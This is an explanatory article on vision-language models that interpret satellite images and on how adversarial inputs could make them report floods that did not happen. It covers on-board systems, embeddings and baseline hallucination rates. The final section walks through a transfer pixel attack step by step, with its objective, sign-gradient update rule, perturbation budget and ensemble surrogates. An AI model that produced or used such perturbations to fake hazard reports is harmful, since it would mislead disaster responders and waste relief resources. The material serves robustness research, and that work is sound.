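# Adversarial Inputs That Make Vision-Language Models Report Hazards That Did Not Happen

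## How a vision-language model turns a satellite image into a report

A vision-language model (VLM) takes an image and text as input and answers in text. Given a photograph and the question "Is there a flood here?", it writes a sentence or a paragraph in reply. VLMs are useful in remote sensing, which means observing the Earth's surface from satellites or aircraft. Satellites collect more pictures than people have time to look at, and more than their radio links can easily carry to the ground. A VLM can go through the pictures and pass on a few lines of text about each. A VLM has been doing this on board a satellite since April 2026.

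A VLM may report a flood where the ground is dry. Usually this is an ordinary error, a false report that nobody tried to cause, as when a cloud shadow looks like water. But someone might also cause a false report on purpose, since relief money, insurance payouts and the next pass of an expensive satellite may all depend on whether a flood happened. That would be an induced false report, and the image, text or document that someone made or altered to cause it is an adversarial input. Researchers have studied adversarial inputs for more than a decade, at first with programs that only sorted pictures into categories.

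How the system works determines where an adversarial input could enter and what it would have to change. To see this, we can follow one satellite image, say of a river town on a dry day, through the system.

### From the camera to the encoder

The example here is NAVI-Orbital, a system developed by NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) and the company Loft Orbital. It ran on Loft's satellite YAM-9 on 16 April 2026. *NAVI-Orbital* (2026), by Juan Delfa Victoria and colleagues, describes that run as the first, to the team's knowledge, in which a VLM processed images entirely in orbit. The VLM was Gemma 3, one of a family of fairly small models whose weights (the numbers set by training) Google lets anyone download. According to Loft Orbital's *YAM-9* (2025), the satellite launched on 28 November 2025, carrying instruments for several customers and four networked computers.

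The camera turns light into counts, one for each pixel in each colour band. These raw counts need correction because some detectors respond more strongly than others, haze brightens everything, and the picture does not line up with a map. Ground stations normally make these corrections before anyone analyses the images. Some of the images that NAVI-Orbital processed in orbit were uncorrected, and the team had not fine-tuned (further trained) Gemma 3 for YAM-9's camera. That the model worked at all on such images is a point in its favour, but we should still expect ordinary errors, since general-purpose models learn mostly from cleaner data.

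Many Earth-observation cameras record near-infrared light, which people who map floods rely on because water absorbs it strongly. Most VLMs accept only red, green and blue, so this information is lost too. A general-purpose VLM therefore usually has to judge whether a town is under water from visible light alone.

Then the picture has to shrink. Gemma 3 takes in a square of 896 by 896 pixels, about 0.8 megapixels. Satellite images can be far larger. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Resuming Vision-Language Inference across Onboard Interruptions*, mention Earth-observation images of up to 44.93 megapixels. Squeeze one of those into the square and each remaining pixel stands for about 56 of the original ones, which is enough to make a flooded street disappear. The alternative is tiling, where the software cuts the image into squares and gives the model one at a time. If the large image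 were itself square, covering it at full detail would take 64 tiles, and about 64 times the computing. (Resizing also disturbs whatever an attacker has done to the pixels, though not always enough to undo it.)

The VLM's image encoder then turns the image into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that the language model can process. Gemma 3's encoder cuts the square image into 4,096 patches of 14 by 14 pixels and computes an embedding for each. It then averages the embeddings of neighbouring patches to produce 256 embeddings, each representing a block of 56 by 56 pixels. Engineers call these visual tokens because the language model processes them much as it processes words.

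Each layer of the encoder mixes information from all the patches into each one. Huang and colleagues wanted to save a VLM's progress whenever a satellite cut the power, but they could not save the encoder's work patch by patch because no patch is finished until all of them are. An attacker might exploit this mixing, since a change in one corner of the image can shift the numbers that represent a town in the middle.

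### Embeddings and cosine similarity

A list of numbers can represent "flood" because of how engineers train the encoder. The standard method comes from CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI published in 2021. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which OpenAI trained together on 400 million captioned pictures from the internet. Both encoders produce lists of the same length, so a picture and a sentence each become an arrow in one shared space, called the embedding space. We can then measure how closely the two arrows point in the same direction.

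Cosine similarity measures that. For two embeddings u and v,

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Here u · v means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results, and ‖u‖ is the length of the arrow u. The value depends only on the directions of the arrows, not their lengths. It is 1 when they point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

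Training goes in batches. Take N pictures with their N captions, and compute the cosine similarity of every picture with every caption, N² numbers in all. N of these belong to true pairs and the rest to mismatches. The training adjusts both encoders so that the true pairs score higher. For picture i, the quantity to be made small is

Lᵢ = −log [ exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ/τ) ]

where sᵢⱼ is the similarity of picture i and caption j, and τ (the "temperature") sets how heavily small differences in similarity count. The fraction is close to 1, and the loss close to 0, only if the picture's own caption beats the other captions in the batch by a good margin. A matching formula runs from captions to pictures, and the training averages the two.

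The encoder learns from captioned pictures, without being told what water is. Pictures of brown water between rooftops tend to come with words like "flooded", so training gives the pictures and the words vectors that point in similar directions. Gemma 3's encoder is SigLIP, a Google model related to CLIP. SigLIP is trained to classify each picture-caption pair separately as a match or not, instead of comparing pairs across the batch, but it produces the same kind of embedding space.

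Real embeddings have hundreds of entries or more, but two are enough to show what an attacker is trying to do. Suppose the caption "a dry town" is at (1, 0), the caption "a flooded town" is at (0, 1), and the picture of the town is at (0.8, 0.6). All three arrows have length 1, so the cosine similarity is the dot product, which is 0.8 with "dry" and 0.6 with "flooded". The model therefore picks "dry". The picture is about 37 degrees from "dry", and the two captions tie at 45 degrees. Turning the picture's arrow a little over 8 degrees toward "flooded" flips the answer, whether water or something else caused the turn.

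In many pixel attacks, the attacker picks a target, such as a caption or a photograph of a real flood, and searches for a change to the picture that raises its cosine similarity with the target but is too faint for a person to notice. The attacker has many values to work with, because an 896-by-896-pixel image in three colours consists of about 2.4 million numbers, each of which can be changed slightly.

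A VLM's language model receives the 256 visual tokens and composes an answer rather than choosing from a list of captions, so an image that scores high against "a flooded town" will not necessarily make it write "flood". A high score does make that more likely, because those tokens are the only information the language model gets about the image. How much more likely varies considerably between models and targets, and can only be determined by experiment.

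### From tokens to text

A small trained layer called the projection converts image embeddings into the kind of embeddings the language model uses for words. Huang and colleagues divide what follows into two phases. In "prefill", the language model processes the visual tokens together with the tokens of the written prompt. In "decoding", it writes the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each new token depends on everything before it.

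Both phases can contribute to false reports. The picture and the instructions reach the language model in one sequence, and little besides training keeps it from treating words in the picture as instructions. During decoding, a model that has written "The image shows flooding" will tend to add matching details, such as submerged roads and a swollen river. A small early mistake can therefore grow into a detailed and convincing paragraph. Researchers call output that the input does not support a hallucination, whether or not someone induced it.

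Running a VLM strains a satellite's hardware. When Huang and colleagues ran Qwen3-VL 2B, a small model, on two satellites, a typical three-minute session processed only eight frames, or more than 32,000 tokens. On one of the two, the work heated the computer's enclosure from 45°C to its 55°C limit in 48 seconds, and the satellite shut the computer off. A system under those constraints has little capacity left to check the VLM's output with a second model.

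NAVI-Orbital uses three software agents built around its VLM, as ScienceAlert described in July 2026. An orchestrator coordinates the run. A detector classifies each image and writes the summary. A dialogue agent lets operators ask follow-up questions about the results in ordinary language. A software framework called LangGraph passes the work from one step to the next. For the dry town, the detector would output a category (perhaps "residential") and a short description of what is in the scene and how the parts relate. An operator could then ask whether the river has left its banks.

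The detector looks for whatever its prompt describes. Making a satellite look for something new used to require writing command sequences, revalidating the onboard software and uploading new program files. With NAVI-Orbital, an operator edits a prompt in plain English and uploads it. The developers note that this lets people who could never have written the command sequences task the satellite. It also means that the prompt's wording helps determine whether the satellite reports a flood.

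In a test on the ground, NAVI-Orbital put 88.16% of 7,960 benchmark images into the right category and misclassified about 940. The images came from a curated version of AID, a collection of aerial scenes with categories such as beach, mountain and farmland. The score is respectable for a small model without special training. But AID has no category for floods or fires, so even a perfect score would not measure the false positive rate for them, which is the share of event-free scenes that a system reports as showing an event.

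The evidence from orbit is thinner. By 1 July 2026 the software had made only two live captures, according to ScienceAlert, with more planned, and no later count seems to be public. The team also tested it on a "flatsat", a satellite's electronics laid out on a bench. They had not examined adversarial prompts, and asked readers to treat the work as a "feasibility result rather than as a robustness characterization", so NAVI-Orbital is not evidence for or against such a system's resistance to attack.

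### What happens to the report

Operators put a VLM in orbit so that the satellite can send down less data. A 44.93-megapixel colour image takes up about 135 megabytes before compression, while a paragraph of text takes up less than one kilobyte. The NAVI-Orbital team calls this approach "semantic compression". Sarah Preston of Loft Orbital told ScienceAlert that the goal is for a satellite to keep a continuous lookout, evaluate what it sees, and report back only when something meets the operator's criteria.

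Sending only the text saves a great deal of bandwidth, but it leaves the analyst without the picture of the dry town, which would show at a glance that the report of a flood is wrong. *StarMind* (2026), a paper on computing in orbit, suggests a middle option in which small models on the sensing satellites do the first encoding and send selected features or tokens to larger models on other satellites or on the ground. This might well improve accuracy, but the features or tokens are no easier for a person to check than a paragraph, and probably harder.

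The next step is to let the report trigger an action. JPL was testing this before it had a VLM in orbit. *How NASA Is Testing AI to Make Earth-Observing Satellites Smarter* (NASA JPL, 2025) describes Dynamic Targeting, which lets a spacecraft decide within seconds where to point its instrument, for instance away from cloud or towards an eruption. In June 2026, Loft Orbital (2026) announced an agreement to fly more of JPL's software, with demonstrations starting that month and further deployments in 2027 and 2028. The aim is to provide near real-time information on wildfires, flooding and other disasters without humans in the processing loop. In one planned demonstration, satellites would task follow-up observations without intervention from the ground.

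A false flood report would then take up a second satellite's time as well as an analyst's. But the follow-up image could also reveal the mistake, since a trick that worked on the first image may well fail on one taken an hour later by a different camera.

*StarMind* argues that large models in orbit should remain "verifiable decision-support components rather than unconstrained controllers". *Satellite Intelligence* (2026), which deals with language models in satellite networks, lays out a procedure. The model proposes a sequence of actions, conventional software tests whether they are physically feasible, and flight software or a human operator gives final permission under rules that engineers set in advance. This should stop a model's mistakes from overheating the satellite or pointing it somewhere dangerous. It would do little about a false flood report, because turning the camera towards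 a dry town is safe and will pass a simulator's tests of thermal limits and trajectories. Validation against physical observations would address this problem, but *StarMind* lists it as an open research question.

### Demonstrations, so far

*Payload Operation Using On-Board Vision Language Model*, which Nevo (2026) presented for the satellite company ImageSat International, describes a project related to NAVI-Orbital. The project ran Gemma-3n, a VLM of about 3.8 billion parameters, on the image-processing computer of a high-resolution satellite design. The model answered in under two seconds on roughly 15 watts, about what a bright LED bulb draws. The test images came from orbit, but it is less clear whether the model has run there, so it is safer to count this as a demonstration of hardware.

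Prithvi, a model built by NASA and IBM, has been tested on flood detection in orbit. In May 2026, NASA described how researchers from Adelaide University and Australia's SmartSat Cooperative Research Centre had uploaded a compressed version to the Kanyini satellite and to a computer on the International Space Station. They tested its detection of floods and clouds on both, but NASA did not give detection rates in the announcement. With a small add-on for each task, Prithvi marks the pixels it classes as water or cloud. It is not a VLM, because it doesn't take questions or write sentences. An attack on it would therefore aim to create a false patch on a map and would not involve a language model. Andrew Du, who led the project, described conversations with satellites as something for the future.

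The longest run of a VLM in orbit among these is Huang and colleagues' 72-hour Earth-observation trial on two satellites. It achieved its aim of showing that a model can resume where it left off after repeated shutdowns, but it was not designed to test accuracy on floods. *Google's Suncatcher satellite runs Gemma 4 in orbit and writes a haiku* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a newer Gemma model sent a haiku to Earth in November 2026. That shows the hardware works, but it doesn't test whether the model can read an image.

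VLMs have processed images in orbit in NAVI-Orbital and in the trial by Huang and colleagues. ImageSat's VLM runs on satellite hardware, and Prithvi detects floods but does not generate text. None of these is a routine service that emergency managers depend on.

### Access, and what counts as success

Studies of adversarial inputs differ mainly in what they assume the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights. This is a large advantage because the attacker can use them to calculate, for every pixel at once, which way to change it to bring the image's embedding closer to the desired one. In a black-box attack, the attacker doesn't have the weights and can at best send the model inputs and see its answers.

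Black-box attackers often prepare the input on a surrogate, a model that is available to them, and then try it on the real target. If it works there too, the attack has transferred. Transfer is most plausible when the two models share an image encoder. Models with similar names may have different encoders, as Gemma 3 and Gemma-3n do.

An attack on a satellite's model can fall between white-box and black-box. Anyone can download Gemma 3, but an outsider may not know the prompt, how the system resizes images, or how the engineers compressed the weights to fit on board. The attacker also has to get a picture to the model, which may be the hardest part. Having the weights doesn't help with this, and studies that assume full control of the pixels skip it. Few people can reach the short path from sensor to encoder on a satellite, but pictures processed on the ground pass through archives and resellers,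 and some ground systems accept them from the public.

Studies also limit how much the attacker may change each pixel value. This limit, called the perturbation budget and written ε, is usually expressed as a fraction of 255. With ε = 8/255, a pixel of brightness 100 may end up anywhere from 92 to 108.

The attack success rate is the share of attempts that meet a study's own definition of success. If someone alters 100 pictures of dry towns, the VLM's description might no longer fit the town in 90 cases, mention water in 30, and report a flood in 4. The attack success rate could correctly be reported as 90%, 30% or 4%, depending on the definition, but only the 4% measures induced false reports of a flood. An attack that aims at one chosen wrong output is called a targeted attack, and it is generally much harder than causing any error at all. A high success rate at causing any error is therefore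 weak evidence that a targeted attack would work.

### Three ways to get a false flood

Suppose the report comes down: flooding in the river town. The town is dry. What went wrong?

A model may report a hazard that did not happen because it misread an unaltered image, one whose pixels are what the sensor recorded. Most ordinary errors are of this kind. But a person can also cause a misreading without altering the image file, by placing something on the ground for the satellite to photograph, wording the question so that it presumes a flood, or giving the model a document that describes one.

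The model may instead have misread an image that someone altered after capture. The town still looks dry to a person, but the changed pixels have moved the image's embedding closer to that of "flooded". Comparing the image with the original file would reveal the change, if someone kept the original. A person who looks at the picture, or a second model with a different encoder, might also catch the error.

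The last possibility is that the model read the image correctly but the image was forged. Someone painted the water in, or had an image generator do it, and the VLM reported what the picture shows. A better VLM would not help, because it would only describe the fake flood more accurately and in more detail. Evidence from outside the picture can help, such as a record of where the file came from, a river gauge reading or another satellite's image from the same day.

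The line between an altered picture and a forged one is not always sharp (a pasted-in puddle could count as either), but a rough test is what a careful person would report from the same picture. If that person would also report a flood, the picture is a forgery and the model described it correctly. The model misinterpreted the picture if the person would see a dry town.

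## False reports that occur without an attacker

A VLM may report a flood in the dry river town even if nobody has altered the picture, the prompt or anything on the ground. We need to know how often this happens, because an attack only achieves something if it causes more false flood reports than the model would make without it. An attack that gets a flood reported in 4 of 100 altered pictures is a small success if the model reported none in the originals, but it did almost nothing if the model reported 3.

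### How often models invent things

*RSHallu* (Zhou, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measures how often VLMs hallucinate on satellite and aerial images in general, and sorts the errors into five types. Two are errors about the whole image, either its attributes (taking a greyscale picture for a colour one) or its scene (calling a railway station a factory). The other three are errors about whether objects exist, what they look like, and how they relate to each other. A false flood could be a scene error, if the model misjudges the whole town, or an existence error, if it invents a pool of water in one corner.

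The test has 2,023 questions about pictures of places such as airports, harbours and car parks. Some are deliberately misleading, such as a question about where the ship is in a picture without one. Experts graded 300 answers from each of seven models, giving 1 to an answer free of hallucination, 0 to an obvious hallucination and 0.5 when they could not tell. Each model's average score is its hallucination-free rate.

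| Model | Designed for | Questions on whether an object exists | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| mPLUG-Owl3 | General use | 86.6% | 69.0% |
| VHM | Remote sensing | 75.2% | 68.3% |
| Qwen2-VL | General use | 74.3% | 67.8% |
| LHRS-Bot-Nova | Remote sensing | 79.5% | 67.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | General use | 56.0% | 53.2% |
| GeoChat | Remote sensing | 41.7% | 44.2% |
| LHRS-Bot | Remote sensing | 43.5% | 36.3% |

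Even the best model lost almost a third of the marks. Specialised training did not reliably help, since the two lowest-scoring models were built for remote sensing. The models tested are small and now old, so their scores are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026. The scores are more relevant to satellites, which must use small models. The test is also harder than ordinary use because Zhou and colleagues included many trick questions. It has no flood category, so the results don't include a rate of false flood reports.

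Zhou and colleagues then tried to reduce the errors, this time with another model, Qwen-VL-Max, grading the answers. The simplest fix was to add a sentence to the prompt warning that the question might mention things that are not in the image. That raised Qwen2-VL's score from 70.4% to 74.6%. For LLaVA-1.5, they also had the model describe the whole picture in one sentence before answering, and the two changes together raised its score from 50.1% to 60.9%. (The abstract calls this a gain of 21.63 percentage points, but that is the relative gain, and the absolute gain is about 10.8 points.) Further training worked better for Qwen2-VL, which reached 77.3% after 30,000 extra examples, half of them with misleading questions. More than one in five of its answers still contained a hallucination.

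### What passes for floodwater

Some false flood reports occur because the ground looks flooded when it is not. *FloodVLM-Pix* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists clouds and cloud shadows, mountain shadows, farmland, and ground that is wet but not under water as sources of error in flood maps. In a colour image, shade can look like deep water because both are dark, and a ploughed field can look like muddy water because both are brown.

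Radar images also contain features that can be mistaken for floods. Flood mappers favor synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which sends out microwaves and records the echo, because it works through the cloud that usually comes with a flood. Smooth water appears dark because it reflects the microwaves away from the satellite. The far side of a mountain also appears dark, since the microwaves never reach it. An irrigated rice field does contain water, so a model is wrong only if it reports that water as a disaster.

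Rivers, lakes and reservoirs can also cause false reports. One picture often can't show whether the water is normally there, so the model needs an earlier picture or a map. *DisasterAgent* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that compares images from before and after an event. Specialised vision tools outline the buildings, roads, fields and water in each image, and the software matches regions that overlap. The system labels a patch of water "expanded" if it covers more than 1.5 times its old area, and "appeared" if it overlaps with almost nothing in the earlier image. An unchanged river is labelled "maintained" and should cause no alarm. The report then cites these regions, so a reader can check the evidence for each sentence. This is a sensible remedy for permanent water, but the system will also label a reservoir "expanded" when it refills after a dry summer.

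General-purpose VLMs learn mostly from ordinary colour photographs taken from the ground, so they are more prone to errors on images from unfamiliar sensors. Zhou and colleagues show a model that mistook a greyscale satellite image for a colour one and then reported ten buildings where there was farmland. Extra spectral bands can also reduce accuracy. In *GEOBench-VLM*, a benchmark of geographical tasks, Danish, Munir and colleagues (2025) packed the bands of the Sentinel-2 satellites into the three channels that GPT-4o and Qwen2-VL accept. Accuracy dropped sharply, especially at telling crops apart. Near-infrared light, which helps people map floods, may therefore only confuse a model that has never learned what water looks like in it.

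Models also miss real hazards. When Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen3.6-Plus a radar image with large flooded areas, it treated the flood as background and described the rest. They suspect that models learn from photographs to look for compact objects, whereas a flood can cover more than 80% of an image. After training on their flood images, Qwen3-VL-4B improved from 0.33 to 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a language model grading how well each description matched a reference. Some of that gain is probably from the model learning how the reference descriptions are worded.

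### Weak use of the image

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Clearly without Training*, trace hallucinations in remote sensing to two failures, which they call "cannot find" and "cannot see clearly". The first can happen even when the picture is clear enough. The answer depends on a small part of a very large scene, and the model spreads its attention (the weight it gives to each part of the image) over irrelevant areas. In the second, the model attends to the right place, but the object there is too small or blurred to recognise. In both cases the model lacks evidence and tends to fall back on what usually goes with such a scene. For example, if asked about flooding in an image of a riverside town, it could report a flood that did not happen.

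In one study, even leading commercial models hallucinated heavily on a set of 371 questions, as judged by three other AI models. Mistakes about objects tended to occur alongside bad reasoning, which suggests that an early misreading leads to errors in the reasoning that follows.

Their remedy is to zoom in on the relevant part of the image. The software compares the model's attention when given the question with its attention when given a general prompt about the scene. It crops the area that stands out, repeats the process within that crop, and then gives the model both the detail and the full picture. If the attention is too diffuse, it skips the cropping, since a crop of the wrong area could make the answer worse. This raised accuracy by 2% to 4% and reduced hallucinations by about 10%. That is a worthwhile gain for a method that requires no training, but most of the problem remains.

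Seven months later, much the same team had a model answer about 20,000 questions and explain its reasoning, then ran a hallucination detector over the responses (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Hallucination-aware Faithful Reasoning in Remote Sensing*). Around two thirds of the responses either had a wrong answer or set off the detector. This figure is rough because the detector is a small model that also makes mistakes. Some responses gave the right answer but invented the reasons for it. In one of the paper's examples, a model describes a swing-like structure with a triangular roof that isn't there. An analyst who gets only text from a satellite would probably find such detail reassuring. Training the model to correct its own reasoning raised average scores by up to 11.64 points across four benchmarks.

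### Language habits

Training text gives a model a strong bias toward likely next words, and "yes" is a common answer to questions about pictures. A VLM's language model processes its input in many layers, and researchers can compute which word it would output if it stopped at any one of them. Zhou and colleagues did this for a question whose correct answer was "No". "No" was well ahead in some of the middle layers, but "Yes" overtook it at the last one. They attribute the change to the final layers giving too much weight to text and too little to the image. This is only one example, but shifting some weight back to selected earlier layers slightly reduced hallucinations in all three models they tried.

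Models also invent place names. In *Measuring and Mitigating Hallucinations in Vision-Language Dataset Generation for Remote Sensing*, Anderson, Cha and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write captions for satellite images shown with a map. They measured the share of proper names in the captions that did not appear in the map data. Maps with street names led to more invented names, probably because street names run at odd angles and are hard to read. Maps without labels led to the fewest, but the captions were vague.

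The researchers also tried asking the model several times and merging its answers, which made no clear difference. They suspect that the model repeated the same false claims from one answer to the next. If so, asking "Are you sure there is a flood?" five times is a poor way to check a flood report.

In January 2026, an office of the US National Weather Service posted a wind forecast for Camas Prairie, Idaho, on a map that showed towns called "Orangeotild" and "Whata Bod". Mellen reported in the Washington Post story *‘Whata Bod’* that neither town exists. The agency confirmed that a local office had used AI to create the base map, and corrected the map. The AI was generating an image rather than interpreting one, so the case isn't evidence of how often VLMs misread satellite images. But it shows that a forecast office can publish obviously invented place names without anyone there noticing.

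### Descriptions of images that never arrived

When a VLM is asked about an image it was never given, it may confidently describe one instead of asking for it. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) call such a description a mirage. In *Mirage*, they wrote 200 questions about images, such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?", and sent them to leading models of late 2025 without any images. On average, the models confidently described what they "saw" more than 60% of the time. With the extra instructions that evaluators commonly add to prompts, most models did so 90% to 100% of the time.

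When the team asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose nonexistent medical images, 200 times for each of five kinds, it reported disease considerably more often than a normal result. Some of the most common diagnoses were emergencies, such as a type of heart attack. A model asked about a nonexistent picture of a river town might similarly favour reporting a flood, since people mostly publish such pictures when the river has flooded, but this is a guess, as the team counted only medical diagnoses.

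Telling the model that the image was missing and asking it to guess made it more cautious. It also made GPT-5.1 less accurate on most kinds of question, which would be surprising if a mirage were only a guess. Asadi and colleagues think a model uses hidden patterns in the questions when it behaves as if it had an image, but not when it has been told to guess.

In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked inside the models and proposed two causes of mirages. In some cases the model answers from habits of language without using visual information, and in others it internally builds something like a false image and answers from that. To test whether mirages also happen when the picture is there, they compared each model's answers with and without it. If the answer stayed the same and the wording was close, they counted it as mirage-like. Simple classifiers could often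 pick out these answers from the model's internal numbers, even with the picture present. The label is imperfect, since a model may use the picture properly and reach the same answer it would have guessed without it. Ben-Levi and colleagues acknowledge that the two causes remain a hypothesis.

With satellite imagery, a false report can start with a file lost between two pieces of software. *Land cover and flood type govern the detection limits* (2026), on a flood-mapping system that its developers tested on 19 events, describes 23 ways the system failed. Getting and preparing the data accounted for eight of them and for 42% of the interruptions. An ordinary mapping program that gets no image will usually crash or produce an empty map, which someone will notice, but a VLM may write a fluent description of flooded streets. Conventional software can easily guard against this by checking that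 a real image has arrived before anyone asks the model about it.

### The missing number for floods

The number we want is a VLM's false positive rate for floods in satellite images. Recent benchmarks come close to measuring it, but don't.

*GEOBench-VLM* draws on more than twenty existing datasets and covers tasks including scene classification, counting, spatial relations and changes over time. Many of its questions are multiple choice with five options. In its examples of disaster assessment, most models recognised fire and flooding, though some probably mistook tsunami damage for flooding, which looks much the same from above. Only Qwen2-VL recognised an earthquake. *GEOBench-VLM* suggests that the other models mistook it for something caused by rain. This error is close to a false report of flooding, but every image in these examples showed a real disaster, and the model only had to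 identify which kind.

*DisasterInsight* (Tehrani, Xu and colleagues, 2026) also covers places where disaster struck, with questions about individual buildings before and after the event. Models were better at spotting visible damage than at identifying a building's function, counting, or writing reports that stick to the evidence.

The benchmark with the most relevant questions, *DisasterVLG* (Diba, Al-Mohannadi and colleagues, 2026), uses 1.24 million ground-level disaster photographs from Twitter. About a fifth of its questions concern things that are absent. For example, a question might ask whether flooding is visible in a picture of a collapsed building. But Diba and colleagues don't report a separate score for flooding, and they had already used a VLM to remove about 3.8 million pictures without signs of disaster. Many of these were no doubt useless, but they included the ordinary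 streets and dry rivers needed to test for false alarms.

Zhang and colleagues took all their images from 247 flood scenes and scored flood maps pixel by pixel, so a model can score well and still put a small false patch of water on every dry scene. *Towards Onboard Continuous Change Detection for Floods* (2026) is more relevant to false reports, though it tests systems that draw maps, not VLMs. On a scene from Brazil, one system marked changes in early images where nothing had changed, while two others correctly marked none. The developers prefer a system that avoids false detections, because each one makes the satellite send down a whole scene at considerable cost. The paper's two example scenes are too few to establish a rate of false detections.

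We have no count of false alarms from VLMs on satellite images of floods, but *From YOLO to VLMs* (2025) gives one for wastewater treatment plants in the Middle East and North Africa. Given no examples, Gemma 3 and three other VLMs found 89% to 97% of the plants, more than a conventional detector did, but they also reported many that weren't there. Another model, DeepSeek-VL2-tiny, raised 851 false alarms, and only 54% of its detections were right. With a few labelled examples in the prompt, it raised 248 false alarms, and 79% of its detections were right. Wastewater plants differ from floods, and the false alarms are counts rather than rates. Still, it is plausible that VLMs also report too many floods when told only what to look for, and that a few examples would help.

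### Ten floods in ten thousand scenes

Even a low false positive rate can give an operator far more false alarms than real ones, because floods are rare. Suppose a satellite photographs 10,000 scenes, 10 of which show a real flood, and the model detects 90% of real floods with a false positive rate of 2%. It reports 9 of the 10 floods, but it also reports a flood in about 200 of the other 9,990 scenes. The operator gets about 209 alarms, of which 9, or about 4%, are real.

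In general, if p is the share of scenes with a flood, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate, then

share of alarms that are real = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

When p is 0.001, the share of alarms that are real depends almost entirely on f, the false positive rate. Raising the detection rate from 90% to 100% adds only one real alarm per 10,000 scenes. For half of the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall from 2% to about 0.09%, or one false alarm per 1,100 dry scenes.

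The same model would look excellent on a benchmark of 500 flooded scenes and 500 dry ones. It would classify 450 of the flooded scenes and 490 of the dry ones correctly, for an accuracy of 94%, and 98% of its alarms would be real. The share of real alarms is higher only because floods are more common in this test. Accuracy is also misleading on the full 10,000 scenes, where the model scores 98% and a program that never reports a flood scores 99.9%. To show with 95% confidence that the false positive rate is below 0.09%, a benchmark would need about 3,300 dry scenes without a single false alarm.

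High benchmark scores may also overstate how well a model interprets images. When Asadi and colleagues removed the images from six widely used benchmarks, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average. They also trained a small model that cannot process images to answer questions about chest X-rays, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. A VLM might likewise learn that the answer to questions about flooding in a disaster benchmark is usually "yes", which would raise its score but make it unreliable for detecting floods.

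An operator could keep only the alarms the model is confident about, which works if the model is less confident when it is wrong. *Leveraging AI multimodal geospatial foundation models for improved near-real-time flood mapping* (2025) found that flood-mapping models were overconfident about both their false positives and their true positives. These models were not VLMs, but the result is a reason to check confidence scores before relying on them.

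Taking a second picture looks more promising. If the errors were independent, 4 of the 200 false alarms (2%) and about 8 of the 9 real ones would remain, so two thirds of the remaining alarms would be real. But the errors are unlikely to be independent, because a mountain casts the same shadow at the same hour the next day and the rice field will still be wet. Using a different kind of sensor, or comparing the picture with one from before the alleged flood, should remove more of the false alarms.

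The system in this example produces 200 false flood reports without an attack, so someone who only wanted to waste the operator's time would not need to attack it. But most of those reports would be for places with shadows or rice fields. On these numbers, someone who wanted a false report for a particular town on a particular day would have a 2% chance of getting one without an attack.

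## Small pixel changes that make a model describe a different scene

An attacker can alter a picture to get a false flood report. The most studied method changes nearly every pixel by an amount too small for most people to notice, so that the image encoder produces embeddings like those of a different scene.

Small pixel changes can make a model misdescribe an overhead image. *GeoThreat* (Fu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) made GPT-5-mini, a small commercial VLM, describe the wrong kind of place, such as a parking lot, in 50% to 71% of attempts. No published test seems to have used a flood as the false scene.

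### The attack step by step

The attacker starts with two pictures. The source is the real picture of the dry town, and the target is a picture of what the attacker wants the model to report, such as a flooded town. The attacker also needs a surrogate encoder whose weights are available, usually a version of CLIP.

The surrogate turns both pictures into embeddings, and the attacker measures the distance between them. Fu and colleagues use one minus the cosine similarity. The attacker then looks for a change δ to the source that solves

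minimise L(f(x + δ), f(xₜ)), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i

Here x is the source picture written as a list of pixel values, xₜ is the target picture, f is the surrogate encoder and L is the distance. The list δ holds the change to each value, and δᵢ is its i-th entry. The condition keeps every change within the perturbation budget ε. The model under attack is not in the formula because the attacker computes δ using only the surrogate and relies on transfer.

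A picture of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours has 150,528 values, far too many to adjust by trial and error. But anyone who has the surrogate's weights can compute the gradient, which gives for each value whether raising it would increase or reduce the distance, and how strongly. The attacker moves every value one small step in the direction that reduces the distance, then computes the gradient again:

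x̃ᵏ = Clip[ x̃ᵏ⁻¹ − α · sign(∇L(x̃ᵏ⁻¹)) ]

In this rule, x̃ᵏ is the picture after k steps, starting from the unaltered source, and ∇L is the gradient of the distance. The sign function keeps only whether each gradient entry is positive or negative, so every value moves by the same step size α. The minus sign makes the distance go down. If a value has moved more than ε from the original, Clip sets it to the nearest allowed value.

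Fu and colleagues used 300 steps of 1/255 each and limited the total change in each pixel value to 16/255. If the gradient pushes a value upward at every step, the value reaches this limit after 16 steps and clipping holds it there. The remaining steps are still useful because the best direction for one value can shift as the others change.

These small changes matter because they all push the embedding in the same direction. Suppose moving one value by one level raised the similarity to a flood by a ten-millionth. Moving all 150,528 values by 16 levels would raise it by about 0.24, if the effects added up. In the earlier two-number example, where "flooded" scored 0.2 below "dry", that would change the answer to "flooded". Random noise of the same strength does much less because most of its effects cancel out.

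People often miss these changes even when they look for them. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, mixed 25 altered photographs with 25 clean ones and asked participants to label each. The participants spotted 42% of the altered ones at ε = 16/255 and 27% at 8/255. These were everyday photographs, and a faint pattern might be easier to see on a smooth lake or a bare field.

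### Why attackers use several encoders

A change tuned on one encoder can depend on details that no other encoder shares, such as the grid that cuts the picture into patches. Zhao and colleagues found that gradients for two crops of the same picture had little in common even when the crops shared most of their area, because a small shift changes which pixels fall into which patch. A change tuned to a grid of 16-pixel patches may therefore do little to an encoder with 14-pixel patches.

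The usual answer is to average the distance over several surrogates:

L_ens(x̃, xₜ) = (1/S) Σₛ L(fₛ(x̃), fₛ(xₜ))

where S is the number of surrogates and fₛ is the s-th of them. A change that works on one encoder and backfires on the other four gains little here. The changes that survive should rely on features that the encoders have in common, and the model under attack may well have them too.

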